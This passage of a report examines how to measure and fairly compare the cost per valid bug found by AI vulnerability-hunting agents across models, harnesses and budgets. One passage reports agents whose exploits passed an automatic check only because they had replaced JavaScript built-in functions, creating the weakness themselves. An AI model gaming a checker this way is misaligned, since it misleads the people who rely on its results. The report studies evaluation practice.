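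Vendors often leave the cost of human checking out of their figures. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares four ways of searching open-source code by their "cost per true positive", which appears to include only the cost of running them. The last column below adds 20 minutes of checking per finding at $100 an hour.

| Harness and model | Share of known bugs found | Precision | Published cost per true positive | Estimate with checking |
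|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.6% | 71.4% | $0.77 | $47 |
| Detailed prompt, GPT-5.5 | 9.2% | 68.8% | $0.68 | $49 |
| Claude Security, Opus 4.8 | 12.2% | 63.6% | $72.55 | $125 |
| Semgrep Multimodal, Opus 4.8 | 43.5% | 69.4% | $0.62 | $49 |

Semgrep, which sells the product in the last row, advertises that it costs less than a hundredth as much per bug as Claude Security. When the cost of checking is included, the difference falls to a factor of about two and a half, and the other three rows are practically equal. A stronger argument for Semgrep's product is that it found more than three times as many bugs, because a harness can have a low cost per valid bug and still miss nine bugs in ten.

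The average is also a poor guide to the price of additional bugs. For every 1,000 known vulnerabilities, the GPT-5.5 prompt would find 92 for about $63 in model charges and the Opus prompt 126 for about $97. The extra 34 bugs cost about $1 each, which is more than either average. Someone deciding whether to pay for a larger search needs to know this cost per extra bug.

### Hindsight in the OpenBSD and FFmpeg searches

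In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues described using Claude Mythos Preview to search for flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the TCP code that an attacker could use to crash any OpenBSD machine that accepts TCP connections. The run that found the flaw cost under $50, but the full search of a thousand runs cost just under $20,000.

The cost of such a bug includes more than the $50 run that found it, because nobody could have known in advance which run to pay for. Carlini and colleagues also say that the lower figure "only makes sense with full hindsight". Each agent concentrated on a different file, so the run's success also depended on starting with the right one. A few runs might be enough for someone who already knew which file to examine, but much of the other $19,950 was spent finding that out.

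The cost per valid bug also depends on which bugs are counted. The search produced "several dozen more findings", which could mean roughly 36 to 60.

| What counts as a bug | Number | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| The TCP flaw alone | 1 | up to $20,000 |
| The TCP flaw and half of the other findings | about 19 to 31 | up to $650 to $1,050 |
| The TCP flaw and all the other findings | about 37 to 61 | up to $330 to $540 |

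The first row is right for someone who wanted only a flaw as serious as this one. The last row assumes that all the other findings are valid and distinct, which Carlini and colleagues do not say. They had a final agent confirm that each report was "real and interesting", but sent only the most severe to human experts.

None of these figures includes the experts' time. Reviewing 40 findings at 20 minutes each would add about $1,300, a small share of the total, whereas experts' time made up a large share of the o3 estimate. Mythos Preview ran the software to test possible bugs before reporting them, and the second agent filtered the results, so the $20,000 already covered much of the checking. Even at two hours per finding, expert review would add $8,000, less than half the cost of the runs.

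In the second search, several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing program, cost about $10,000. They uncovered a 16-year-old flaw in its H.264 video decoder and several other important vulnerabilities. Carlini and colleagues encountered no false positives there, because AddressSanitizer confirmed each crash. FFmpeg's developers had fixed three of the additional vulnerabilities in version 8.1, and many more were still in private disclosure. Counting only those three gives about $3,300 each, and the figure will fall as more fixes become public. A cost per valid bug should therefore be reported with its date, particularly if bugs count as valid only once maintainers accept them.

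### How the definition of a success changes the figure

Ni, Christodorescu and Jia (2026), in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning*, built a harness for JavaScript packages. Agents using GPT-5 mini look for places where an attacker's input could reach a dangerous operation, then write an exploit, and a program checks whether the exploit has the intended effect. The average cost was $0.089 per package overall and $0.084 for packages that the agents successfully exploited. Total spending divided by the number of valid exploits was $0.050. Ni and colleagues call both the $0.084 and the $0.050 a cost per valid exploit.

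The $0.084 figure leaves out the packages where the agents failed. This is the hindsight error again, but it hardly matters here because failures were rare. The $0.050 figure includes all spending but counts several exploits in one package separately. If one fix would stop more than one of them, the cost per distinct bug is higher.

Both figures are low mainly because almost every package in the benchmarks was known to be vulnerable. Ni and colleagues also ran the agents on 260 packages published or updated in December 2025, which they selected by searching the code for risky patterns. The agents produced exploits that passed the automatic check for 84 of these packages, but only 36 passed manual review. In some of the rejected cases, the agent had created the weakness itself by replacing one of JavaScript's built-in functions.

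If these packages also cost $0.089 each, the model charges were about $23, or $0.28 for each package that passed the automatic check and $0.64 for each that passed manual review. Spending 20 minutes reviewing each of the 84 packages that passed the automatic check, at $100 an hour, would add $2,800 and raise the cost per package that passed manual review to about $78. The true model cost was probably higher, since newer packages tend to contain more code, and the reviewers' strict rules may have excluded some real flaws. Even so, a report could reasonably put the same harness's cost per vulnerability at 5 cents or at $78.

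Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project for Anthropic published in December 2025, avoided most of these problems. They searched smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money. An agent attacked a simulated copy of the blockchain, and an attack succeeded if the agent's balance rose by a set amount, so people hardly needed to check the results. They ran GPT-5 once on each of 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, for $3,476. It found two it could exploit.

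That makes $1,738 per vulnerable contract, including the unsuccessful runs. Dividing the cost per run, $1.22, by the hit rate, 2 in 2,849, gives the same figure. With only two successes, the range is wide, about $480 to $6,300 based on the Wilson interval for the hit rate. Xiao and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, which apparently found the same two flaws and cost more per token. Counting both models, the experiment probably cost more than $3,500 per distinct bug.

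The figure also depends on which contracts they searched. They started with 9.4 million and kept those that were being traded, had public source code, and had at least $1,000 available to trade. A better filter would lower the cost even with the same model. The result is also old. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview outperformed every other model it tested on an updated version of the benchmark from the same project.

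### Where the tokens go

*Where Do the Tokens Go?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 200 runs on tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to find a real flaw in a C or C++ project and write an input that crashes the program. The runs used 777 million tokens. Finding and understanding the relevant code took 43.1 percent of them, and working out how to trigger a flaw took 17.3 percent. Extra models, such as one that shortens the agent's history, used 7 percent.

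Reading takes so many tokens partly because an agent normally sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 100,000 tokens, but the agent has sent 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50), or 2.55 million, in total. Providers reduce this cost by caching text they have already processed and charging less when the same text arrives again. According to Willison, OpenAI launched o3 with a 75 percent discount on cached input. With that discount and a price of $2 per million tokens, the 50 steps would cost about $1.43 instead of $5.10.

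Because of caching, the harness that uses the fewest tokens isn't always the cheapest. A harness that shortens or rewrites its history sends less text, but the provider may no longer recognise that text and may charge full price for it. Lu and colleagues suggest that cutting off old history may save less than caching. They also tested four add-ons meant to make agents more efficient. The results below are for Codex with GPT-5.5 on ten tasks. The third column counts only inputs that stop causing a crash once the developers fix the known flaw.

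| Set-up | Tasks with a crash | Crashes due to the known flaw | Hours | Total cost | Cost per crash | Cost per known flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 8 | 5 | 3.6 | $21.43 | $2.68 | $4.29 |
| AgentDiet (shortens the history) | 8 | 8 | 1.8 | $15.94 | $1.99 | $1.99 |
| Revelio (suggests likely flaws) | 10 | 6 | 0.8 | $24.75 | $2.48 | $4.13 |
| PAgent (shows which code an input reached) | 10 | 7 | 3.7 | $17.00 | $1.70 | $2.43 |
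| CodeGraph (maps calls between functions) | 7 | 5 | 7.7 | $15.62 | $2.23 | $3.12 |

Revelio was the fastest, CodeGraph had the lowest total cost, PAgent was cheapest per crash, and AgentDiet was cheapest per known flaw. Revelio cut spending on GPT-5.5 by about 39 percent, but the extra models it used for preparatory work raised its total cost to 15 percent above that of Codex alone.

However, none of these rankings is reliable with only one run per task. On 20 different tasks, AgentDiet and PAgent both cost considerably more than Codex alone. The totals also leave out the cost of developing each set-up, which belongs under setup in the formula.

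### Why dollars, tokens and hours give different rankings

Dollar costs can change while the model stays the same. On 10 June 2025, OpenAI cut o3's price by 80 percent. *O3 is 80% cheaper and introducing o3-pro*, the announcement on OpenAI's forum (edwinarbus, 2025), describes it as the "same exact model". The 10 million input tokens in Heelan's larger experiment would have cost $100 the day before the cut and $20 the day after. At the new cached price of $0.50 per million (VentureBeat, 2025), they could have cost as little as $5. A cost comparison between a model tested in May and another tested in July could therefore reflect the price change more than any difference between the models.

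The bill may differ even from that day's list price. In a reply to OpenAI's announcement, one customer reported being charged the old rate for a large job almost two hours after the new price was supposed to have taken effect. It is best to record the actual bill, the date, and the numbers of new input, cached input and output tokens, so that anyone can recalculate the cost at current prices.

Price changes don't affect token counts, but a token from a small model counts the same as one from a large model that costs many times more. Token counts would therefore miss most of the benefit of a portfolio of cheap models, for example. Models also divide text into tokens differently, so the same file can produce different counts. Counting only successful runs leaves out the tokens used in failed ones. Xiao and colleagues report that the median number of tokens in a successful exploit fell by about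 70 percent over four generations of Claude models. Successes became more efficient, but the cost per exploit also depends on how often the models failed.

Subscriptions and free credits can make the cash cost meaningless. If a tester has a $200 monthly subscription and uses it for one search, the search costs $200, but if they would have paid for the subscription anyway, the search appears to be free. With free credits, somebody else pays. Such testers can report what they paid, but should also give the list price of the tokens they used, since someone repeating the search would probably have to pay it.

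Machine hours and expert hours measure different things, so their sum has no clear use. Running a hundred agents at once shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the bill. The shorter wait matters to a team trying to fix a flaw before attackers find it. Expert hours are a cost and belong in the formula at the expert's hourly rate.

### When to include severity or bounty value

The basic figure should count every valid bug equally, since weighting bugs by importance adds another judgment that readers may dispute. If the searcher only wants serious bugs, the simplest approach is to divide all the spending by the number of bugs whose severity an independent expert has confirmed. In the expert review that Anthropic reported in May 2026, 90.6 percent of the findings were valid but only 62.4 percent were as serious as claimed, so each confirmed serious bug cost about 45 percent more than each valid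 one. Using the model's own severity ratings would have hidden this difference.

A bug bounty is a reward that a software maker offers for reporting a flaw. To work out whether a search pays for itself, someone looking for bounties can subtract its total cost from the rewards they actually received. They shouldn't count the advertised maximum, because the software maker may reject the report or rate the flaw as less serious. Many valuable bugs earn no bounty, so a low reward doesn't mean that a bug is harmless.

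Smart contracts are unusual because an exploit has a measurable value. The two exploits that GPT-5 found were worth an average of $1,847 each, which left an average profit of $109 each after model costs. That profit was fragile. One exploit was worth about $2,500, so the search would have lost nearly $1,000 if GPT-5 had found only that one. The same flaw would have been worth almost $19,000 a few months earlier, when the contract held more money.

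Averages of this kind also depend heavily on a few large cases. The models exploited 19 flaws in the benchmark contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended, and two of those flaws accounted for 92 percent of the total value. Xiao and colleagues found that an exploit's value depended mainly on how much money the contract held and almost not at all on how complex its code was. The model that earns the most per dollar may therefore have been lucky in its targets, and its cost per valid bug is a better measure of how well it searches.

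## Setting up a fair comparison between models and harnesses

To compare two models, a tester runs both in the same harness, and to compare two harnesses, the tester runs the same model in both. Someone choosing between two products can test each with its own model and harness, since customers get them together, but the test won't show which of the two caused any difference in results.

One experiment can contain several of these comparisons. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven models search twelve parts of the Windows kernel for bugs, using only the compiled programs. GPT-6 Sol found 116 distinct bugs and Kimi K3 found 15. Both ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the gap comes from the models, although Codex may suit OpenAI's models better. Claude Opus 5 found 56, but it ran in Anthropic's Claude Code.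 Comparing its result with Sol's is a reasonable way to choose between the two products, but not to decide which model is better.

*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* also ran its models through several base harnesses, and warns that this accounts for part of the difference between models. The *Revelio* post scanned nine projects with a single set-up, which can't show how much the harness or the model matters, although the post's title claims that the harness is as important as the model.

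### A two-by-two design

The smallest design that can separate the two effects runs two models in each of two harnesses. Suppose a tester looks for 100 known bugs and gets these invented results:

| | Simple harness | Harness with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 40 |
| Model B | 20 | 60 |

Model A finds 10 more bugs than Model B in the simple harness, but Model B finds 20 more in the harness with tools. The tools add 10 bugs for A (from 30 to 40) and 40 for B (from 20 to 60). Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of the harness depends on the model. Its size here is the difference between the two gains, 40 − 10 = 30 bugs. With no interaction, the gap between the models would be the same in both harnesses.

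Now suppose the tester had run only Model A in the simple harness and Model B with tools. Model B would have found 30 more bugs. Changing the model first splits that gap into −10 for the model and +40 for the harness. Changing the harness first splits it into +10 for the harness and +20 for the model. Both calculations are correct, so "the model's contribution" has no single value. The average of the two model figures, +5, doesn't describe the gap between the models in either harness, so it is better to publish all four results.

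Measuring an interaction as precisely as a simple gap takes twice as many runs in each cell if the results are equally noisy, because an interaction combines four results instead of two.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) recommend either using one harness for every model or varying both in a grid. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks, and a different model did best in each harness. They count six ranking reversals, the most that a grid of this size allows. However, three equally good models would produce all six by chance almost half the time, and the models were at most 5 points apart within any one harness. The results are better evidence that the harness affects performance than that it changes which model is best, because all three models did best in the most elaborate harness.

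Rerunning the same model and harness unchanged helps to distinguish an interaction between them from luck. *What Does a Harness Buy?* includes such reruns and still found a few apparent interactions on programming tasks. With one model, the harness OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the two other harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue answers that hit the output limit. With another model, on a harder set of tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than one of those two.

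### Choosing an equal budget

Even when the models use the same harness, a tester has to set a budget for each one. Suppose a project contains 20 bugs. A large model finds each of them in 30 percent of runs, and a small model in 10 percent. A run of the large model uses 1 million tokens, costs $10 and produces 10 findings, including false positives. A run of the small model uses half a million tokens, costs $1 and produces 4 findings, also including false positives. For each model, the average number of distinct bugs found in k runs is 20 times its pass@k.

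| Held equal | Runs of large model | Runs of small model | Bugs found by large model | Bugs found by small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 runs | 2 | 2 | 10.2 | 3.8 |
| 2 million tokens | 2 | 4 | 10.2 | 6.9 |
| 20 findings to check | 2 | 5 | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| $20 spent on runs | 2 | 20 | 10.2 | 17.6 |

The small model does better only in the last row, where someone has to check 80 findings instead of 20. If each finding takes 20 minutes to check at $100 an hour, as in the o3 estimate, two runs of the large model cost $687 including the checking. The same money pays for about five runs of the small model, which find about eight bugs, fewer than the large model finds in its two runs.

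Comparing systems on an equal number of runs, as pass@1 does, suits a developer who scans each change once. Comparing them on equal tokens suits a researcher who doesn't want price cuts to affect the results. A team with plenty of computing credit and few experts is limited by the time it takes to check findings. For most buyers, the best choice is to compare systems at equal total spending, including the cost of checking.

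Comparing models or harnesses over the same number of runs can hide large differences in spending. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) found that changing the harness could change the token cost 40-fold while moving the pass rate by at most 8 points. In *The History Is the Detector*, one GPT-5 mini run cost about $161 and one GPT-5.5 run about $900, so five or six GPT-5 mini runs could be done for the price of one GPT-5.5 run. Ten GPT-5 mini runs covered at least 97 percent of what any of the stronger models flagged, but they cost more than one GPT-5.5 run, and nobody had yet confirmed the findings by running the code.

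Kim and colleagues gave each model 3 million output tokens per target. They chose output tokens because every provider counts them, whereas running time depends on the provider's servers and input tokens depend on caching. In their results, this shared limit did little to equalise spending.

| Model | Harness | Distinct bugs | Cost of runs | Cost per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 116 | $4,318 | $37 |
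| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 56 | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | Grok Build | 25 | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex | 19 | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | Codex | 15 | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | Codex | 13 | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Codex | 4 | $92 | $23 |

Sol found the most bugs, and DeepSeek had the lowest cost per bug. The money spent on Sol would have paid for about 20 DeepSeek searches, but we can't tell from the table how many bugs those searches would have found. DeepSeek found 10 bugs in its first million tokens per target, 7 in the second million and 2 in the third, so a longer search might have added little, though 20 fresh searches might have found more.

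### Plotting success against spending

A curve of distinct valid bugs against spending is much more informative than a single point. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Grok found 18 bugs in its first million tokens per target but only one in its third. Sol found 51 in its first million, 22 in its second and 43 in its third. Someone who had stopped Sol after the second million would probably have concluded that it had few bugs left to find, so it is risky to extend a curve beyond the budget the testers tried.

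The token budget can also change the result of a comparison between harnesses. Kim and colleagues gave Sol different disassemblers, tools that turn a compiled program back into readable code. After 1 million tokens per target, Sol had found an average of 46 bugs with either Ghidra or IDA Pro. After 2 million, it had found 70 with Ghidra and 85 with IDA Pro. IDA Pro's advantage is uncertain because much of it comes from two of the twelve targets.

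*More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), recommends plotting curves of performance against compute because newer models tend to gain more from extra compute, so a low limit can hide much of their advantage. AISI measures the difficulty of a hacking task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. One recent model had an 80 percent chance of success on tasks of about 40 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 4 hours with a limit of 50 million.

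In other tests, extra spending yielded few or no additional bugs. Team Atlanta's *More CPUs Won't Find More Bugs* describes tests on 54 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. A conventional fuzzer found 8 of them with 3 processor cores and 12 hours per target, and the same 8 with 50 cores and 24 hours. Team Atlanta then ran several models in its own harness, which combines language models with the fuzzer. The open model GLM-5 found 35 vulnerabilities for $392, while three flagship models found 37 to 41 for about $2,400 to $3,100. Each extra bug found by using a flagship model instead of GLM-5 cost roughly $400 or more, compared with GLM-5's average of $11 per bug.

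A tester can run one experiment with a high spending limit, record how much the agent had spent at each success, and use that record to work out what any lower limit would have produced. This works only if the agent doesn't know its limit, since an agent that knew it had less to spend might plan differently.

### Refusals and cost per success on Cybench

*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) used this method to compare models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag puzzles from security competitions. Every model ran in the same harness, with a command line and Python, and tried each puzzle three times, for 117 attempts per model. The agents were not shown their spending limits.

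| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Refused attempts | Cost per solve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | 7 | $1.16 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | 0 | $1.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $2.10 | 79.5% | 10 | $1.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | 5 | $3.18 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | 0 | $1.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $2.10 | 65.8% | 39 | $1.43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | 106 | $0.42 |
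| Claude Fable 5 | $2.10 | 0% | 117 | none solved |

The $0.80 row comes from the same DeepSeek attempts as the $2.10 row, but counts only the successes that cost no more than $0.80. With the higher limit, DeepSeek solved about four more puzzles for another $18.45, or roughly $4.60 each, far above the average of $1.03. The same increase added less than 3 points for GPT-5.5 and 19 points for Opus 4.8, which was run the previous month. A test with only the lower limit would have made Opus 4.8 look much weaker.

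The costs per solve appear to be the cost of all three rounds divided by the average number of puzzles solved in one round, because otherwise the average Opus 4.8 attempt would have cost more than its limit. Spending per successful attempt was therefore about a third of each figure, or $0.39 for GPT-5.5.

GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve, at $0.42, but it solved only 9.4 percent of puzzles. It refused 90.6 percent of attempts, and the counts imply that it succeeded in all 11 of the others. Refusals cost almost nothing (Fable 5's 117 refusals cost $1.64 in total), so they hardly raised Sol's total. Sol's cost per solve therefore reflects mainly the few attempts it didn't refuse and is a poor guide to what the remaining puzzles would cost, which is why cost per success is useful only alongside the success rate.

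Kassianik and colleagues count refusals as failures. This is right for a customer who would meet the same refusals, but misleading as a measure of skill. From their counts, GPT-5.6 Terra appears to have solved 77 of the 78 attempts it didn't refuse, or 99 percent, compared with 86 percent for DeepSeek v4 Flash. Leaving refusals out isn't fair either, because a model that refuses the hardest puzzles would then look too good. A better approach is to report refusals separately and also compare the models on the puzzles both attempted. A model that refuses everything can't be ranked. *Discovery or Memorization?* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra no score after the provider's safeguards blocked all 20 of its attempts.

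Refusals can also depend on the customer's account. After OpenAI verified the account that Kassianik and colleagues were using, Sol's success rate rose from 9.4 to 87.2 percent in a new run less than two weeks after the first. Verification probably explains most of that rise, but other things may have changed too, since Luna's rate fell from 79.5 to 72.6 percent.

These results don't transfer directly to searches for unknown bugs. Each Cybench puzzle has a solution that its designer put there, and finding the flag immediately confirms success. In an open-ended search, there may be no bug to find, and there may be no immediate way to confirm a reported one.

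### The same code, instructions and checker

Both sides of a comparison need the same code and the same hints. Heelan gave o3 hints, so its hit rate isn't comparable with that of a model searching the whole kernel. When Yang and colleagues tested six agents on running applications, access to the source code raised the average success rate from 11 to 18 percent.

Prompts can unintentionally favour one model. If a developer spends weeks improving a prompt with one model and then tries a second model with the same prompt, the first has an advantage. To avoid this, the tester can either spend equal effort tuning a prompt for each model, using bugs that don't appear in the final test, or give both models a plain, untuned prompt.

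A harness's built-in instructions may also limit which flaws the model reports. According to *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Claude Code's built-in security review instructs the model to ignore one type of flaw and to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Opus 5 found 9 of the 20 known flaws of these types with the built-in review and 16 with a general prompt. A tester who used only the built-in review might have attributed the missed flaws to the model instead of the instructions.

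Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is hard to equalise. Each provider decides what "high" means, so two models with the same label may use very different numbers of tokens. Kim and colleagues used the highest setting available for each model, which suits a test of what models can do at their best. Default settings are closer to what most customers will see. A tester who can afford it can run several settings and plot the results against spending.

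Both sides need the same checker, but its rules may still favor one style of report. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, OpenAI's Codex Security with GPT-5.6 Sol identified the right file for 80 of 108 known vulnerabilities. It got credit for only 34, because the rules required line numbers within two lines of the right places and it often gave the start of the function instead. A ten-line margin would have added 37 matches for Codex Security and none for the conventional scanner made by Snyk, whose employees ran the study. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under both a stricter and a looser rule.

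A model that checks reports may favour its own. Kim and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol to judge every model's findings, including its own. They reduced the risk of bias by replaying each crash on fresh machines and having people review the verdicts, and the reviewers changed 10 of 334. Testers can also hide from the checker which model wrote each report.

### Known bugs that a model may have seen

A model may recall a known bug instead of finding it if its training data included the bug's public description or fix. This is called contamination. Yang and colleagues measured its possible effect by removing product names and other identifying details from applications with known vulnerabilities. On 20 of these vulnerabilities, six agents succeeded in 51 of 240 attempts without these details and in 98 with them. For the file server Copyparty, they succeeded in 2 of 12 attempts without the details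 and in all 12 with them.

Only part of that increase comes from agents recalling the answer. Agents mentioned specific past vulnerabilities or known weaknesses in about a quarter of the attempts with names. They sometimes used general knowledge of the product, which would also help them find a new bug in it. Results without names may therefore understate how well the agents would do on familiar software.

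Contamination affects some models more than others, so it can change rankings as well as raise scores. Kassianik and colleagues also tested models on a public exercise in which the player investigates the records of a simulated attack. With only the questions and not the records, GPT-5.5 earned 55 percent of the points and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 18 percent. With full access to the records, GPT-5.5 earned 81 percent and Terra earned 92 percent.

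Agents with internet access can look up the answer during the test. In early runs for *What Does a Harness Buy?*, agents using DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71 percent of attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and blocked access. Kim and colleagues also blocked access, and they compared the dates of later Windows fixes with each model's training cutoff or release date. They concluded that at most 27 of the 248 findings could reflect a fix in the model's training data. Testing on unpublished bugs avoids most of this problem, but the total number of bugs to find is then unknown.

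### Enough runs, with results paired by bug

Success often depends far more on the bug than on the model. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a set of programming tasks, the choice of task explained 32 percent of the variation in success, the model 2.7 percent and the harness 0.3 percent. A fair comparison should therefore test the models or harnesses on the same bugs and compare their results bug by bug.

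Suppose one model finds 60 of 100 bugs and another finds 50. If they were tested on different sets of bugs, equally good models would produce a gap this large about one time in five. If they were tested on the same bugs, only the bugs that one model found and the other missed matter. If the first model alone found 12 and the second alone found 2, then by McNemar's test, equally good models would produce a split this uneven only about 1 percent of the time. If the split had been 30 to 20, testing on the same bugs would have made almost no difference.

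The test needs one result per bug for each model. A tester with repeated runs should calculate each model's hit rate on each bug and then compare those rates, because ten runs on each of 20 bugs still cover only 20 bugs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that 45 tasks would detect a gap of a dozen points only about half the time, while 445 tasks would detect a 5-point gap 80% of the time.

Without reruns, evaluators can mistake luck for the benefit of a bigger budget. Yang and colleagues retried ten vulnerabilities that no agent had found within 20 minutes and $5, this time allowing an hour and $50. Eight of 160 planned attempts succeeded, but five of those finished within the original limits, so those five might also have succeeded in a second try with the original budget.

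### Which comparisons are fair

| Comparison | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two models in one harness, with the same code, checker and budget | Fair | Only the model differs, although the result may not hold in another harness |
| Two harnesses with the same model, code, checker and total spending | Fair | Only the harness differs, although the result may not hold for another model |
| Two products as sold | Fair if the report credits the product and not the model | The model and the harness both differ |
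| One run of an expensive model and several runs of a cheap one | Fair if total spending is equal, including checking | Extra runs find more bugs but produce more findings to check |
| A model that often refuses and one that rarely does | Fair if the report counts refusals separately | The success rate mixes skill with the provider's rules |
| Two models with a prompt tuned on one of them | Fair if the other gets the same amount of tuning | The prompt may suit only the first model |
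| Two models on known bugs, when only one could have seen the fixes | Unfair | One model may be recalling the answers |
| pass@1 for one model and pass@10 for another | Unfair | The second model gets ten chances |
| Cost per valid bug, without the number of bugs found | Unfair | A model can score well by finding a few easy bugs |
| One model given the vulnerable function and another the whole project | Unfair | The first model has much less to search |
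| Totals from two studies with different checkers | Unfair | The same findings could produce different totals |

Readers can apply these tests only if the testers publish enough detail. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, reviewed 100 papers on security agents and found that their methods of assessment were often incomparable. Zhang and colleagues propose that every result come with a "harness card" listing the tools, limits, retry rules and checks around the model. For a search for vulnerabilities, a report should disclose at least:

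- the exact model version, reasoning effort, account access and dates of the runs
- the harness version, prompts, tools and any extra models
- the code and hints supplied, and whether the agents had internet access
- the number of runs, the spending limits, and how the testers counted refusals, crashes and attempts that hit a limit
- what counted as a valid bug, who or what decided, and how the testers merged duplicates
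- the number of findings, valid bugs and distinct bugs, with results for each bug and each run
- the tokens, dollars and hours of checking
- for known bugs, when the fixes became public and when each model's training data ended

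## A worked comparison: 24 model configurations on one codebase

Ganni Galea Curmi and Ben Wilde ran each of 24 combinations of model and agent software twice on the same production code for *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (October 2026). They published the counts for each run as well as the averages, so readers can recalculate the main figures, and some of those figures change when recalculated.

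The code belongs to a TypeScript gateway that receives requests from applications and passes them on to various AI providers. Galea Curmi and Wilde call it Conduit and are withholding its real name because some of its flaws are still unpatched. Conduit's source is public, so it may have been in the models' training data. But the flaws were not public at the time of the scans, so the training data could not have included a published description or fix.

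Conduit lets a caller choose which host to contact. In one of the confirmed flaws, an outdated route skips the check on that host, so an attacker can make Conduit send a request, with the provider's credentials attached, to a machine the attacker controls.

### From source files to confirmed bugs

Every configuration used DeepSec, an open-source harness from the cloud hosting company Vercel. DeepSec first scans the code for risky patterns without using a model, as Vercel's *Introducing deepsec* explains. In Conduit, this scan selected about 150 files. In the next stage, Process, an agent investigates these files in batches and writes up its findings. In the last stage, Revalidate, the same model rereads each finding in a fresh session and decides from the source code whether it is real.

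Galea Curmi and Wilde then did their own review of the remaining findings. They merged duplicate reports under the one-fix rule described earlier and had a model from a different family review each new finding. They counted a bug only after a proof-of-concept attack worked on a local copy of Conduit.

Conduit's maintainers might still not accept all of these bugs as vulnerabilities. A login system or network rule outside the source code may already block the attack, and the maintainers may consider some risks acceptable.

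The agents also reported ordinary software defects that an attacker could not exploit. The study counts these separately as correctness bugs, and the figures below exclude them unless otherwise noted.

### Results for each configuration

The table gives averages over two runs for ten of the 24 configurations, including the highest and lowest false-report rates and costs.

| Model | Valid security bugs per run | False-report rate | Published cost per bug |
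|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 121 | 15.0% | $0.87 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 105.5 | 10.6% | $0.11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 | 5.9% | $0.87 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.5 | 16.8% | $0.05 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.5 | 6.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5 | 15.8% | $1.34 |
| Minimax-M3 | 69.5 | 34.5% | $0.28 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 50 | 5.5% | $0.50 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.5 | 12.8% | $2.90 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 21 | 20.8% | $0.01 |

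Expensive models did not generally find more bugs. GPT-5.6 Luna found more bugs than GPT-5.5 at less than a tenth of the cost per bug, but a somewhat higher share of its reports were false.

The false-report rate is close to the false discovery rate, but it also counts a finding as false if the reviewers could not resolve it or could not complete a proof. Of the 1,091 distinct findings in the final list from all the experiments, which includes correctness bugs, 841 were valid, 243 were false and seven remained uncertain. Counting those seven as false raises the overall rate only from 22.3 to 22.9 percent.

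More importantly, the rates cover only findings that the model kept after reviewing its own work. They can be compared with the rate of 10 to 20 percent that Vercel reports from its own use of DeepSec, but not with o3's 78 percent in Heelan's experiment, which describes raw output. Eight of the 24 configurations were within Vercel's range, five were below it and eleven were above it, so a harness's advertised error rate may not apply to a customer who uses a different model.

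Two runs are too few to rank configurations that are close together. GLM-5.3-Flash found 77 bugs in its first run, which alone would have ranked it tenth, and 110 in its second, which would have ranked it second. GLM-5.3 came first both times. Some configurations also changed between runs. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 35 bugs to 64, but its reasoning setting was different, and Qwen 3.8 had a different hosting provider and a different way of calling tools.

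The configurations also differ in the separate agent program that DeepSec uses for the investigation. The study used five of these programs, including Codex for OpenAI's models and Claude Code's software for Anthropic's. Fifteen models shared a simple one called mini-SWE-agent. GLM-5.3 and Minimax-M3 used the same program, so GLM-5.3's lead over Minimax-M3 is better evidence about the models than its lead over GPT-5.5, which used a different one.

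The 48 runs found 265 distinct security bugs, of which the study classes 91 as critical or high severity. GPT-5.6 Luna found the most of these, averaging 60.5 per run. That is about two thirds of the serious bugs, compared with 40 percent of all the bugs, so a single run may be better at finding serious flaws than its total suggests. However, the severity labels come from the models' own reports. Reviewers corrected the labels they challenged, but Galea Curmi and Wilde say maintainers' feedback suggests the models usually overstate severity.

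### Overlap between runs and between models

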